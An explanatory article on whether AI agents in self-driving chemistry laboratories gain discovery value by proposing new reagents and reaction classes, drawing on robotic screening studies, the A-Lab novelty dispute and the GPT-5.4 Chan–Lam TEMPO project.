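# Letting AI agents choose new reagents and reactions: discovery value against chemical hazard

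## What does it mean for an AI agent to expand a chemical search space?

An AI agent is a language model that plans steps, uses tools and acts on the results. Chemists have begun to connect such agents to laboratory robots, which carry out the reactions that the model describes in text. An agent's search space is the set of experiments it may propose. Limits on the chemicals, reaction types, conditions (such as temperature and time) and quantities define that space. A campaign is a series of experiments that serves one goal under one set of limits. In a closed search space, people fix the limits before the campaign and the agent cannot change them. In an open search space, the agent may propose additions during the campaign. Expanding the space means making such an addition, for instance a chemical that nobody had put on the list.

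*Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part I* (Coley, Eyke and Jensen, 2020) argues that any scientific discovery amounts to a search through possibilities. A common estimate is that 10<sup>60</sup> molecules of limited size could be built from just five elements. In virtually every case of computer-assisted discovery, according to the paper, the real space is much larger than the part open to the program. People narrow it to one family of compounds, or to one step with a few adjustable settings, partly to apply their own expertise and partly because a small space is easier to automate. The equipment narrows it further.

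### One reaction and the names of its parts

Chan–Lam coupling joins a carbon atom in one molecule to a nitrogen atom in another. Medicinal chemists value it because carbon–nitrogen bonds are common in medicines and the reaction works under mild conditions. In *TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings*, Rzymkowski, Zhang and colleagues describe a version that can run at room temperature in ordinary air, with an inexpensive copper catalyst of low toxicity.

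The substrates are the two molecules that the chemist wants to join. One is a boronic acid, which carries a boron group at the carbon where the new bond will form. The other supplies the nitrogen and might be a primary sulfonamide, a type of molecule related to many anticancer and antimicrobial drugs. The catalyst, a copper compound, speeds up the reaction without being used up. However, each round of the coupling leaves the copper in a spent form, and an oxidant (a chemical that takes electrons from others), usually oxygen from the air, has to restore it before the next round. A base helps by pulling a hydrogen ion off the nitrogen partner, and the solvent is the liquid in which the reaction takes place.

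The oxidant and the base are reagents, chemicals added to bring about or assist a reaction. IUPAC, the body that standardises chemical terms, uses "reactant" for a substance that the reaction consumes, but notes that older writers called those substances reagents too. One chemical can also play several roles. Cissé, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?*, describe a solvent that dissolves the reagents, carries heat and supplies the acid that catalyses the reaction, all at the same time. A list of permitted names therefore leaves out how each chemical will be used, and an agent can propose a chemical listed as a solvent for a different role.

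Chemists usually measure a reaction's success by its yield, the amount of product obtained as a percentage of the maximum the substrates could give. A reaction that could make 10 milligrams but makes 4 has a yield of 40%. Chan–Lam yields fall when the boronic acid breaks down before it can react, and they have historically been low with primary sulfonamides.

A reaction class is a family of reactions that make the same kind of chemical change, and chemists can define it broadly or narrowly. Reactions that join carbon to nitrogen form a broad class that includes both Chan–Lam coupling and the palladium-catalysed Buchwald–Hartwig reaction. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) treats Chan–Lam coupling as a class by itself. The definition matters for a rule such as "the agent may work within this class", because the broad definition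 would let the agent use a different metal and different substrates.

### The loop, and who picks the next experiment

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots run it, instruments measure the outcome, and the software uses the result to choose the next experiment. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*, divide such a laboratory into the automated instruments, the AI that designs the experiments, and a software layer that coordinates the two and stores the data.

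*Integrating autonomy into automated research platforms* (Canty, Koscher and colleagues, 2023) describes a platform that runs the full loop to discover dye-like molecules. The system predicts which molecules should have the desired properties, plans how to make them, and arranges the reactions on plates with 96 small wells. It then makes, isolates and measures the products and uses the measurements to update its predictors. The designers intended it for general use, but it works only between 5 and 200 °C and its design compromises on reactions that cannot tolerate air. Many laboratories speed up the loop with high-throughput experimentation, running hundreds or thousands of very small reactions in parallel.

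In most self-driving laboratories a numerical optimiser does the choosing, and the most widely adopted kind is Bayesian optimisation. MacKnight, Regio and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers*, set out its cycle. The software first fits a statistical model to all the results so far. For every untested combination *x*, that model gives a predicted outcome μ(*x*) and an uncertainty σ(*x*). A second formula turns the pair into a score, and the software recommends the combinations that score highest. One common formula is

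score(*x*) = μ(*x*) + κσ(*x*), for every *x* in the search space *S*,

where the number κ sets how much the search rewards uncertainty. Take κ = 1. A combination with a predicted yield of 40%, give or take 5, scores 45. One with a predicted yield of 30%, give or take 20, scores 50 and goes first, because it might turn out much better than expected.

The optimiser scores only members of *S*, so no amount of data will give a chemical outside *S* a score. Even inside *S*, the method has no information about what the chemicals are. Cissé and colleagues describe a robot at Liverpool that adjusted a ten-component mixture for making hydrogen from water with light. Three of the components were dyes, and all three made the results worse. The algorithm dropped each dye separately without generalising to dyes as a class, so it would have considered a hundred dyes one by one.

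A language-model agent has no such set built in. It produces text, so it can name any chemical. OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Production of the OAI-M1-03 Research Proposal*, a summary of GPT-5.4's reasoning about Chan–Lam coupling, goes through solvents, copper salts, ligands (molecules that bind to the metal and change its behaviour) and oxidants, dropping many of them a paragraph after introducing them. People can still restrict what such a model suggests. Cissé and colleagues instructed their models to suggest only the ten available chemicals during the optimisation. They lifted the restriction for the closing recommendations on future work, and the models then typically proposed new additives.

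MacKnight and colleagues gave their models the full list of valid options and used a software mechanism to make them select from it, but the models still sometimes named something else. These errors only wasted a turn, because the "experiments" were lookups in tables of published results. With real equipment, a prompt isn't enough to keep a space closed, and software must check each proposal and accept or reject it. Language models can still work well in a closed space. In the same study, the leading models consistently matched or beat Bayesian optimisation on the five datasets with a single goal. The rules of the campaign determine whether a space is open, whichever kind of software is choosing.

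### Four degrees of freedom

Degree 1 is the freedom to adjust temperature, time and concentration in a fixed recipe. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) gives a clear example using simulated reactions. For each of several well-known reactions, the software controlled six variables: temperature from 0 to 150 °C, pressure from 1 to 10 bar, and bounded ranges for the amount of catalyst, the reaction time, the acidity and the share of water in the solvent. It could choose any values within these ranges, but it could not swap the catalyst.

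Degree 2 adds a choice from a fixed list of chemicals. One of the datasets that MacKnight and colleagues used covers a carbon–carbon coupling with four options for one substrate, three for the other, seven bases, eleven ligands and four solvents. That makes 3,696 possible reactions, all defined from the start. The boundary with degree 1 is not sharp. In the simulated version of the hydrogen experiment, the software set the amounts of ten chemicals and could leave out nine of them by setting their amounts to zero.

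At degree 3, the agent proposes a chemical from outside the menu for a known reaction class, as GPT-5.4 did when it suggested the mild oxidant TEMPO for coupling primary sulfonamides.

Degree 4 is the freedom to propose a new reaction class. The nearest example is a process for turning common amines and aldehydes into carbon-linked molecules, conceived by Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 and Maria, a system from the company Molecule.one. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* describes the process as reductive amination and nitrogen deletion in one pot. Reductive amination is an established reaction, so a strict reader might call this a new combination and place it between degrees 3 and 4.

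Degrees 1 and 2 are possible in a closed search space, but degrees 3 and 4 need an open one. Limits on conditions and quantities are also part of the space, so raising the maximum temperature from 150 to 200 °C expands it even if no new chemical is involved.

An agent can explore new parts of a chemical search space without expanding it. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026), on air-sensitive solid materials, describes a style of reasoning that took the search into "previously unvisited chemical space". An unvisited region can still lie within the limits that people set at the start. An agent with a large closed menu may spend a whole campaign in such regions without asking to add anything to the menu.

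### Counting the experiments

Suppose a Chan–Lam campaign can use 10 oxidants, 8 solvents and 5 temperatures, with everything else fixed. Any oxidant can be combined with any solvent at any temperature, so the space holds 10 × 8 × 5 = 400 experiments. If the agent proposes an eleventh oxidant, the space grows by 8 × 5 = 40 experiments, to 440.

How much the space grows depends on which list the agent extends. Adding one option to a list of *n* enlarges the space by a fraction 1/*n*, so a ninth solvent would add 50 experiments and a sixth temperature would add 80. The same rule applies to the larger search spaces of real chemistry, where a twelfth ligand in the 3,696-reaction dataset would add 336 reactions. Adding a new kind of ingredient enlarges the space more. If the agent asks for an optional additive, every existing experiment can be run with or without it, and 400 experiments become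 800.

These figures are for one pair of substrates. Rzymkowski and colleagues tested 12 sulfonamides against 8 boronic acids, or 96 pairs, and over a set that size the eleventh oxidant would add 3,840 reactions. The purpose of an optimiser is to avoid having to run them all, but approving the oxidant without further conditions permits every one. The count also doesn't measure hazard, which depends on how the oxidant behaves with each chemical already in the search space.

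### Three meanings of "novel"

Coley and colleagues note that "novel" is ambiguous in discussions of discovery. They also warn that if researchers artificially restrict what counts as known, a system that finds something chemists already knew has not made a discovery. For an agent's proposals, it helps to separate three meanings of the word.

A chemical can be new to a laboratory even if it is widely used elsewhere, as when the laboratory first orders a common solvent. The supplier's safety data and published experience with the solvent already exist, and the staff only have to read them.

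A chemical can also be new only in a particular role, and TEMPO was new in this sense at most. Rzymkowski and colleagues bought their reagents from ordinary suppliers, according to their supporting information. Lam and co-workers had already tried TEMPO in their original study of Chan–Lam coupling and found that it only occasionally did better than oxygen. Its use for primary sulfonamides was new. A reviewer of such a proposal can look up the chemical but may find little about the mixture.

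Finally, a substance or reaction can be new to chemistry, meaning nobody has reported it before. This is hard to establish. According to *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI*, a news item on chemeurope.com, most products of the Gemini 4 process do not appear in two large commercial catalogues. This suggests that they are new, but a molecule missing from a catalogue can still be present in the literature. This kind of novelty does not require an open search space. For example, combining each of 12 familiar sulfonamides with each of 8 familiar boronic acids gives 96 products, some of which may never have existed before.

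### The disagreement

People who build and use these laboratories disagree about how much of this freedom to grant. In *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, Coley (2026) calls the best current systems "fenced-in explorers" and sees the lasting challenge as giving them more room, because the molecules society needs probably lie beyond what today's push-button equipment can make. Jastrzębski, who led Molecule.one's side of the GPT-5.4 project, stresses in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like* that the model was not choosing from a fixed menu, and expects cheap parallel experiments to make risky ideas worth testing. An argument for tighter limits is that people can examine a closed list in full before anything runs. Although its project had an open-ended goal, OpenAI limited it to a known coupling reaction, had chemists select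 the proposals that reached the laboratory and left them in control of the equipment. It presents those restrictions as part of doing the work responsibly. Lee and colleagues want future laboratories to be both "safe" and "creative". Much of the disagreement depends on how many worthwhile discoveries lie outside the lists people would write in advance, and on whether human review can keep pace with additions to those lists.

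## Does the value of autonomous discovery lie in new reagents and reaction classes?

The case for giving agents an open search space rests on three claims: a closed space can return only what people put into it; the largest advances in chemical synthesis came from reactions that nobody foresaw; and robots now run so many experiments in parallel, at so little cost, that unlikely ideas are worth trying. If all three are right, a laboratory that fixes its list of chemicals gives up its best chance of an important result. Before language models arrived, chemists had already tested much of this case with robots that mixed chemicals and checked for unexpected results.

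### Does a closed space return only what people put in?

In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. Coley and colleagues quote her early in their review of automated discovery, and also mention a milder worry that relying on robots might make lucky accidents rarer. In their view, a platform becomes more autonomous as people remove constraints on it. They compare a toy slot car, which sets its own speed on a fixed track, with a self-driving car in a city. Both cars adapt to their surroundings, but the self-driving car has fewer constraints.

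In the second half of the review, *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part II*, Coley, Eyke and Jensen (2020) are more sceptical about what such platforms had achieved. They look back at 14 of the best examples and remark that automated systems are useful laboratory assistants but have arguably yet to "discover" anything. In most of these projects, an expert had chosen one quantity to improve and limited the options the system could search. One robot chose among 270 candidate drug molecules, and another adjusted a reaction's concentration, temperature and time and picked one of eight catalysts. Each team assumed that a good answer lay within those limits. Coley and colleagues thought that a wider search space might need less expert knowledge to set up and might raise the odds of an unexpected or superior result, as long as the robots could still do the experiments. This was a judgement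 that they did not quantify.

In the 2026 essay on "fenced-in explorers", Coley attributes the limits on exploration mostly to equipment, because a laboratory can pursue only the hypotheses that its instruments can test. Coley argues that the bottleneck is making and testing molecules, rather than coming up with ideas, and calls this problem the "execution gap". Permitting more chemicals does not help a robot that cannot handle a sticky powder. The essay therefore supports wider search spaces, but mainly those that better robots, sensors and planning software would make possible.

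Critics make a similar objection, that an autonomous laboratory can succeed only if the answer lies in the "convex hull" of its tools, meaning some combination of equipment that its builders already thought to connect. In geometry, the convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages. Critics also argue that such a laboratory could miss a discovery like penicillin. Alexander Fleming was not trying to maximise a yield when he noticed in 1928 that a mould was killing his bacteria. Suppose instead that a robot is altering bacteria to make more of a useful chemical, and one of its designs happens to produce a powerful new antibiotic. The antibiotic kills the culture, the software records a yield of zero, and the search moves away from that design, even though the antibiotic is the most valuable thing it has found.

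Measuring how many bacteria were still alive might have rescued that antibiotic, but permission to use new reagents would not have. The geometry also fits tools better than chemicals, because two chemicals can react to form a third that is not an average of them. The products can therefore vary even when the list of ingredients is fixed.

### Robots that went looking for accidents

In *Discovery of an α-Amino C–H Arylation Reaction Using the Strategy of Accelerated Serendipity*, McNally, Prier and MacMillan (2011) at Princeton reasoned that if lucky discoveries are a matter of probability, running many random reactions should produce some. They chose a pool of molecules that a chemist would not expect to react with one another in pairs, so that any reaction they saw would probably be unfamiliar. A robot placed every possible pair in the wells of 96-well plates (a pool of 19 molecules gives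 19 × 18 ÷ 2 = 171 pairs) and added the same catalyst, solvent and other ingredients to each pair. The chemists repeated this with one catalyst system after another.

An instrument separated each mixture and measured the masses of its components, and software compared the results with a library of known substances. A large amount of a heavy product suggested that the two molecules had joined. The chemists then judged whether the reaction was unexpected and whether anyone might want to use it. They designed the process so that one person could run and analyse about 1,000 reactions a day.

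They started with metals such as palladium, ruthenium, gold and iron, and within 3,500 experiments they found new catalysts for three known reactions. To improve their chances of finding something unforeseen, they moved to photoredox catalysis, a young field in which a catalyst absorbs visible light and then passes single electrons to other molecules. Within 1,000 experiments under a household fluorescent lamp, they found a new reaction that joins an aromatic ring to the carbon atom beside the nitrogen in an amine. The kind of molecule it makes appears in 8 of the 100 top-selling medicines of the time. The first yield was 11%, and changing the solvent, the base and above all the catalyst raised it to 85%.

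The robot could not add anything to its pool, and the finished reaction needs only materials that chemists can buy. On the scale of the four degrees of freedom, the choice of chemicals was at degree 2, but nobody had limited the reaction class. The search space did grow at one important point, when people switched from ordinary metal catalysts to light-driven ones between sets of experiments.

A group in Glasgow let the software make more of the choices (Dragone, Sans and colleagues, 2017, *An autonomous organic reaction search engine for chemical reactivity*). The robot worked through a three-step sequence with four possible reagents at each step, which makes 64 routes. At each step it continued with the reagent that caused the largest change in the mixture's infrared spectrum. It reached previously unreported molecules without running most of the routes.

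*Controlling an organic synthesis robot with machine learning* (Granda, Donina and colleagues, 2018) describes the next, better-known version, in which the robot had 18 reactive molecules to combine in twos and threes. That made 969 possible experiments (153 pairs and 816 trios), which would have taken 27 days at 36 a day. The software detected reactions by comparing each mixture's spectrum with the sum of its ingredients' spectra. A chemist had trained it on 72 examples, and it was right 86% of the time. A second model learned which ingredients tended to be reactive. With results from slightly more than a tenth of the mixtures, it could predict the rest with over 80% accuracy.

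A chemist then followed up promising mixtures by hand and found four new reactions, with yields between 18% and 28%. The group compared them with about 3.5 million known reactions by measuring how closely the starting materials resembled the products. All four were among the most unusual 10%, and one was among the most unusual 1%.

Coley and colleagues objected that all 969 mixtures would have fitted on miniature plates, which would have taken less time and material. The algorithm looked for reactive mixtures, not new reactions. People then identified the new reactions by manual analysis, which is prone to error. The software also represented each molecule only by a label, so it could not predict anything about molecules beyond the 18 it was given.

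These are good objections to the claim that the robot's learning led to the discoveries, but not to the discoveries themselves. The closed list of 18 chemicals still contained at least four reactions unknown to science. If a technician with plates could have run all the possible experiments, finding those reactions required neither an intelligent search nor any addition to the list. A later Glasgow robot, described in *Robotic Modules for the Programmable Chemputation of Molecules and Materials*, had similar success with 15 inputs and 1,018 reactions. It found a new light-driven reaction and an unsuspected behaviour of a well-known reagent, which reacted with itself to form five new carbon–carbon bonds.

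The hit rate was about 1 in 1,000 for the Princeton light-driven search and 4 in 969, or roughly 1 in 240, for the Glasgow robot of 2018. These rates are hard to compare because the Princeton chemists started from molecules they expected not to react and kept only a reaction that looked useful, while the Glasgow chemists started from reactive molecules and reported reactions with low yields.

### How much did synthesis owe to accidents?

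McNally and colleagues open with three standard methods of forming bonds, the Friedel–Crafts, Wittig and Brown hydroboration reactions, all of which chemists found while their experiments had other aims. These examples show that accidents matter. But we can't estimate what share of progress came from accidents using a list of famous ones, because it leaves out the advances that went to plan and the accidents that led nowhere. The claim that the *largest* advances were unforeseen may well be true, but this evidence doesn't establish it.

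These accidental discoveries also depended on somebody noticing an unintended product and being free to drop the original aim. The Princeton search left that step to people. An optimiser with yield as its only goal would treat the same product as a failure, however many reagents it could choose from.

Changing the goal of an optimisation can reveal unexpected reactions even without new chemicals. Coley and colleagues describe a project in which Amara and co-workers used an ordinary optimisation algorithm to raise the yields of unidentified side products from a catalytic reactor. Experts then inferred from the successful conditions which reactions were producing them. This kind of search only needs to vary temperature and similar settings, so it is possible at degree 1.

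New chemicals become important after someone has noticed an unexpected result. The Princeton reaction was a curiosity at 11% yield and became useful only with different ingredients. The history of accidental discovery therefore supports the freedom to pursue results nobody asked for and the freedom to use whatever chemicals those results call for, but only the second requires an open list of chemicals.

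### What cheap experiments make worthwhile

Cheap experiments help an unlikely idea in a way that a short calculation can show. If each experiment has a chance *p* of revealing something new, and the experiments are independent, the chance of at least one success in *N* experiments is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

If *p* is 1 in 1,000, about the rate of the Princeton light-driven search, the 36 experiments that the Glasgow robot could run in a day would give a 3.5% chance of a discovery. A thousand experiments, one day's work at Princeton, would give 63%, and three thousand would give 95%. Real plates are less predictable, since many wells share an ingredient and tend to succeed or fail together. Even so, an idea that doesn't justify a month of a chemist's time can be worth testing if a robot can do it in an afternoon. By 2020, according to Coley and colleagues, plate methods could run thousands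 of reactions an hour on nanomole quantities, which for a typical drug-like molecule means less than a thousandth of a milligram.

This is the strongest of the three claims, and both Jastrzębski and Coley make it. Coley expects that autonomous laboratories might let chemists test ideas they would otherwise dismiss as too slow, too expensive or too uncertain. However, someone must also identify the products. A robot can detect a change in a well without identifying what formed, and no library has an entry for a substance that nobody has made before. Coley and colleagues found that software could usually interpret results with little trouble, except for new molecules and materials. In Glasgow, a chemist had to repeat the promising reactions by hand and isolate the products before anyone knew what they were. At a thousand results a day, following them up takes far more effort than producing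 them.

Cheap experiments also affect whether an agent is needed. In a small space they remove the need to choose, which was the complaint about the 969 mixtures. A laboratory running 1,000 reactions a day can test all 10,000 reactions in a space in ten days without an agent. But it could never work through the 10<sup>60</sup> molecules that might exist, so success in an open space depends on the quality of the suggestions. An agent is useful there if it raises *p*. If 1 in 50 of its ideas worked, 50 experiments would have about the same chance of success as 1,000 random ones. Robotic screening can't show whether language models are that good, and chemists have had evidence on this only since projects such as those with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 4.

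### What closed spaces have produced

Closed searches have also produced results that chemists wanted but did not have. In 2022 a team led by Martin Burke at the University of Illinois and Bartosz Grzybowski looked for better conditions for Suzuki–Miyaura coupling, a widely used reaction that uses palladium to join two carbon atoms. They focused on heteroaryl partners, which have rings containing an atom such as nitrogen as well as carbon. Most optimisation finds the best conditions for one pair of substrates, but those conditions may fail on the next pair. The team wanted a single set of conditions that would work well across many pairs.

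The researchers could not test every purchasable building block, so they used software to group the blocks by structural similarity and took a typical member of each group. *Considerations in Pursuing Reaction Scope Generality* describes the resulting design of 11 substrate pairs, selected to make the products as different from one another as possible, with 3 solvents, 2 bases, 2 temperatures and 4 catalysts. That makes 48 sets of conditions and, according to *AI Approaches to Homogeneous Catalysis with Transition Metal Complexes*, 528 combinations in all. The software picked the experiments that would most reduce uncertainty about which conditions were general. The best conditions, drawn from only nine solvents, bases and catalysts in total, doubled the average yield of a widely used benchmark.

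Charles Schroeder, a co-author of the study, told the Illinois News Bureau that extending the approach to other kinds of carbon–carbon bond was an exciting possibility. People would have to draw up a new menu for each extension, which is modest work compared with the experiments.

Closed spaces can also be very large. *Highly parallel optimisation of chemical reactions through automation and machine intelligence* describes a search for conditions for a nickel-catalysed coupling used to make a medicine. The menu of 50 ligands, 4 nickel compounds, 4 bases, 10 solvents, 3 co-solvents and 5 temperatures gave 120,000 combinations, which a rule about solvent boiling points cut to 88,000. Several of the 96 experiments in the first batch had yields above 50%. In the next batch the software tried lower temperatures and got no more than 12%, so it went back to hotter conditions with new combinations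 of ligand, solvent and base. The people who wrote the menu knew every compound on it but had little idea which combination would work best.

The clearest example at degree 1 is *SPACESHIP (2025)*, a study of gold nanoparticles. Its software mapped the conditions under which the particles form, learning from both failed and successful attempts. The map was 90% accurate after 23 experiments and 97% accurate within 127, whereas checking it took a full grid of 625. Although gold nanoparticles are a familiar subject, the confirmed region of workable conditions was 8 times larger than on maps drawn from the literature for round particles, and 4 times larger for rods. The study describes its exploration as "constraint-free" because the software adjusts its estimate of the feasible region as results come in, but the software was still varying the conditions of a known synthesis.

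Cissé and colleagues tested whether a language model's knowledge helps when the model can't introduce new chemicals. They gave five reasoning models a simulated version of the Liverpool hydrogen experiment and a simulated game of pétanque with seven variables. With ten levels for each of ten ingredients, the chemistry problem nominally has ten billion mixtures, although a limit on total volume excludes many. Most of the mixtures make almost no hydrogen. Bayesian optimisation alone chose its first 50 experiments at random, and it found a good mixture in that phase in only one of 20 repeated runs. Combining a language model with an optimiser worked better, especially early on, because the model's hypotheses gave the search a starting point.

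OpenAI's o3 gave the best and most consistent results after 150 experiments. In some settings, a language model alone did as well as or better than one combined with an optimiser, and it did best when it could reason after every experiment. So an agent's chemical knowledge is useful even if the agent isn't allowed to add chemicals to the list. The study could not measure how much more the agent would have achieved with that permission, because the simulation could only score the ten chemicals on the list.

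None of these projects shows whether closed searches miss something better. The Illinois conditions are the best of 48, and a solvent, base or catalyst that wasn't included might beat them. But the results do suggest that a closed search space can contain something valuable that its designers don't already know.

### The A-Lab and its "novel" materials

The most disputed closed search took place at the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley. People chose a fixed list of target compounds from databases of crystals that calculations predict to be stable. Software trained on published recipes proposed how to make each one. Robots weighed, mixed and heated inorganic powders, then examined the product with X-rays. If less than half of the product was the target, another program suggested a different recipe. Because the robots worked in open air, the starting materials had to be stable in air.

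The original abstract of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* reported 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Several months later, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined each product in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none was new.

Their main objection was that the calculations behind the targets give each element its own fixed positions in the crystal, whereas in many real materials two elements share the same positions at random, as sodium and potassium do in a mixed crystal of their chlorides. Chemists regard the ordered and disordered forms as different structures but can't always tell them apart with X-rays, particularly if the two elements have similar numbers of electrons. Leeman and colleagues judged that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably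 disordered compounds that chemists already knew. They also found that a mixture of known substances better explained some samples, and that other researchers had reported three of the compounds after the database's cut-off date but before the A-Lab paper appeared. They argued that anyone claiming a new material has to show that known materials cannot account for the data, and that a good match with the expected pattern is not enough.

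The A-Lab team has since corrected the paper. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say they meant the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, leaving 40 reported successes from 57 targets. After examining the X-ray patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the 40 and classed the other 4 as inconclusive. The retitled article, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), reports a success rate of 63%.

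The corrected count and the criticism partly concern different questions. Szymanski and colleagues count a target as made if either the ordered or a partially disordered version forms, so the figure of 36 measures how often the laboratory made what it set out to make. Leeman and colleagues were asking whether anybody had made those compounds before. A closed laboratory that produces 36 requested compounds in 17 days is useful, but the A-Lab is weak evidence that closed searches find materials new to chemistry.

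Only 30% of the laboratory's 353 recipes worked, and 17 targets never formed. In 11 of those cases the reaction was too slow. The team reground some of the failed samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, which produced two more targets. They write that more reactive starting materials might have helped with others, but that the restriction to simple, air-stable ingredients sometimes left the laboratory with poor routes. The restriction therefore did limit what the laboratory could make, in ways the team could roughly identify, though hotter furnaces and a second grinding would yield some of the missing targets without any new chemical.

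### The experiments nobody reports

These hit rates all come from published work, and chemists seldom publish searches that found nothing. ChemistryViews' *Conditions for Suzuki-Miyaura Coupling Optimized with Machine Learning* notes that existing research often leaves out negative results, and the Illinois team had to test low-yielding conditions because the literature contained so few.

The bias is worse for open searches. Suppose ten laboratories each run 1,000 speculative reactions, only one reaction leads to a discovery, and only the laboratory that ran it publishes. Readers would see a success rate of 1 in 1,000, when the true rate is 1 in 10,000. A failed optimisation in a closed space still produces a best result and a count of what the team tried, and the A-Lab's list of targets made its 17 failures as visible as its successes. An open search has no such list, so readers can't count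 the suggestions an agent dropped, or the campaigns that ended without a paper, unless the laboratory records them.

McNally and colleagues were more forthcoming than most, describing both the 3,500 experiments with metals and the more productive search that followed. But their figures still come from a project that worked, so it would be unwise to assume that one reaction in a thousand will be a discovery when planning a new campaign.

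### Which discoveries need an open space?

The results so far fall into a rough order according to how much freedom each one took.

| What the laboratory gains | Example | Freedom needed |
|---|---|---|
| Better conditions for a known recipe | Gold nanoparticles in *SPACESHIP* | Degree 1 |
| A better combination of known chemicals | The Illinois coupling conditions | Degree 2 |
| A compound that someone has predicted | 36 targets made by Szymanski and colleagues | Degree 2, with a fixed list of targets |
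| An unforeseen reaction between listed chemicals | The reactions of McNally and colleagues and Granda and colleagues | Degree 2 for chemicals, with no limit on reaction class |
| A helpful chemical that was not on the list | TEMPO for primary sulfonamides | Degree 3 |
| A new reaction class designed on purpose | The Gemini 4 process, on a generous reading | Degree 4 |

Unforeseen reactions do not fully support either side. Supporters of openness cite them more than anything else, but robots found them using fixed lists of chemicals. A rule limiting the robots to known reaction classes would have excluded every one of these discoveries, even with the same chemicals available. A laboratory that wants unforeseen reactions from a fixed list has to leave the reaction class open and choose an area of chemistry that others have not already explored thoroughly.

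A chemical missing from the list is a simpler problem, and how much it matters depends on who wrote the list. A person might have included TEMPO, since chemists had already tried it in Chan–Lam coupling. An agent could also help write the list at the start, and people would then check and close it. This would capture some of the value of degree 3 while keeping the space closed during the campaign.

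It would not help with chemicals that only become interesting once the results arrive. After the Princeton chemists saw an 11% yield, they could change the solvent, base and catalyst as they liked. An agent at degree 2 can choose only from what is already on its menu, and must wait for people to set up another campaign before it can use anything else. The closed space may delay the laboratory by only a day, but if people take months or never look at the odd result, the laboratory may miss the discovery.

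## What have agents with an open brief found in the laboratory?

In 2026 the company Molecule.one ran two projects in which it connected a leading language model to its automated laboratory and gave it a broad goal, without a preset list of chemicals. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 improved a known reaction with an old reagent. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 proposed a new way to join two common kinds of molecule, but its first set of experiments failed almost completely. In both projects, people made some of the decisions that determined the outcome.

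Both models worked with Maria, Molecule.one's chemistry software, which turns ideas into instructions for robots and analyses the measurements. Molecule.one's *Research Partnerships* gives the Maria Lab's capacity as 12,000 reactions a week. The reaction volumes are measured in microlitres (a drop of water is about 50). In October 2025, Molecule.one reported that the laboratory had run more than 200,000 reactions in the previous twelve months.

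### Four proposals out of thousands

The GPT-5.4 project began on 4 March 2026 with prompts written by chemists. In each prompt, they asked the model to consider whether a general strategy could improve a particular reaction class, according to Jastrzębski. People therefore supplied both the strategies and the reaction classes. One class was Chan–Lam coupling, where the goal was to make the reaction better suited to large-scale manufacturing.

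GPT-5.4 chose to work on primary sulfonamides, which it identified as valuable substrates that couple poorly, and suggested that mild oxidants such as TEMPO might help. Molecule.one advertises that GPT-5.4 and Maria "picked the research area". Its chief executive, Piotr Byrski, told Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*, only that the model proposed the topic of primary sulfonamides in Chan–Lam coupling and the hypothesis about oxidants. Byrski's account fits the prompts better, because they already named the reaction class.

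The model worked in three phases. In each, it generated proposals and ranked them by criteria such as novelty and practicality. Chemists then read the top-ranked proposals and wrote a new prompt to steer the next phase. The reasoning that led to TEMPO started with an idea about greener solvents, then shifted to a question about how the reaction works. It changed direction again when the chemists told the model to keep its substrates fixed and "explore different reaction conditions".

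GPT-5.4 also dropped ideas that the robots would have handled badly. Jastrzębski says the model considered how the equipment doses liquids, how concentrated the stock solutions could be, whether the chemicals would dissolve and whether the instruments could measure the result. Nobody had given the model a list of chemicals, but the equipment still limited what it could usefully propose.

The system generated and ranked thousands of proposals. Chemists reviewed the few that ranked highest and chose four to test in the laboratory. The companies have described only the TEMPO proposal (OAI-M1-03) in detail. OpenAI reports that experiments also supported two of the others and disproved the fourth, and that analysis is still under way.

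Three successes out of four is a far higher rate than the Princeton robot search's one in 1,000, but success in this project only required a proposal's hypothesis to be supported, which is easier than finding a useful new reaction. The model's ranking and the chemists' judgement had also already narrowed the proposals to these four. They were at most 0.2% of the total, and nobody tested the rest. The result suggests that a language model and expert chemists can together pick ideas worth testing, but it doesn't show how good the model's ideas are without the chemists.

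### What 10,080 reactions found

Maria turned the TEMPO proposal into a detailed grid of experiments. Chemists corrected the plan, gave final approval and helped prepare reagents and supplies. The robots ran about 5,000 reactions, GPT-5.4 analysed the data and proposed a more focused second round, and the robots ran about 5,000 more. The 10,080 reactions compared ten oxidants.

TEMPO stood out. Under the best conditions, the mean yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, and yields improved for 7 of the 8 boronic acids and 10 of the 12 sulfonamides. The number of reactions with a yield above 30% rose from 15 to 36 of the 96 possible pairs (15.6% to 37.5%). That increase may matter more to a medicinal chemist than the change in the mean, because a chemist who needs a small sample for testing can often manage with a 30% yield but not with 5%. Even so, at the mean yield, about three quarters of the possible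 product does not form.

According to the preprint, as Buntz summarises it, TEMPO helps the carbon–nitrogen bond form and suppresses the side reaction that destroys the boronic acid. The reaction needs stoichiometric amounts of TEMPO, comparable to the amounts of the substrates, rather than the trace a catalyst would require, so its price matters, particularly in manufacturing. In the second round, a much cheaper relative, 4-hydroxy-TEMPO, worked nearly as well. It is also easier to remove from the product.

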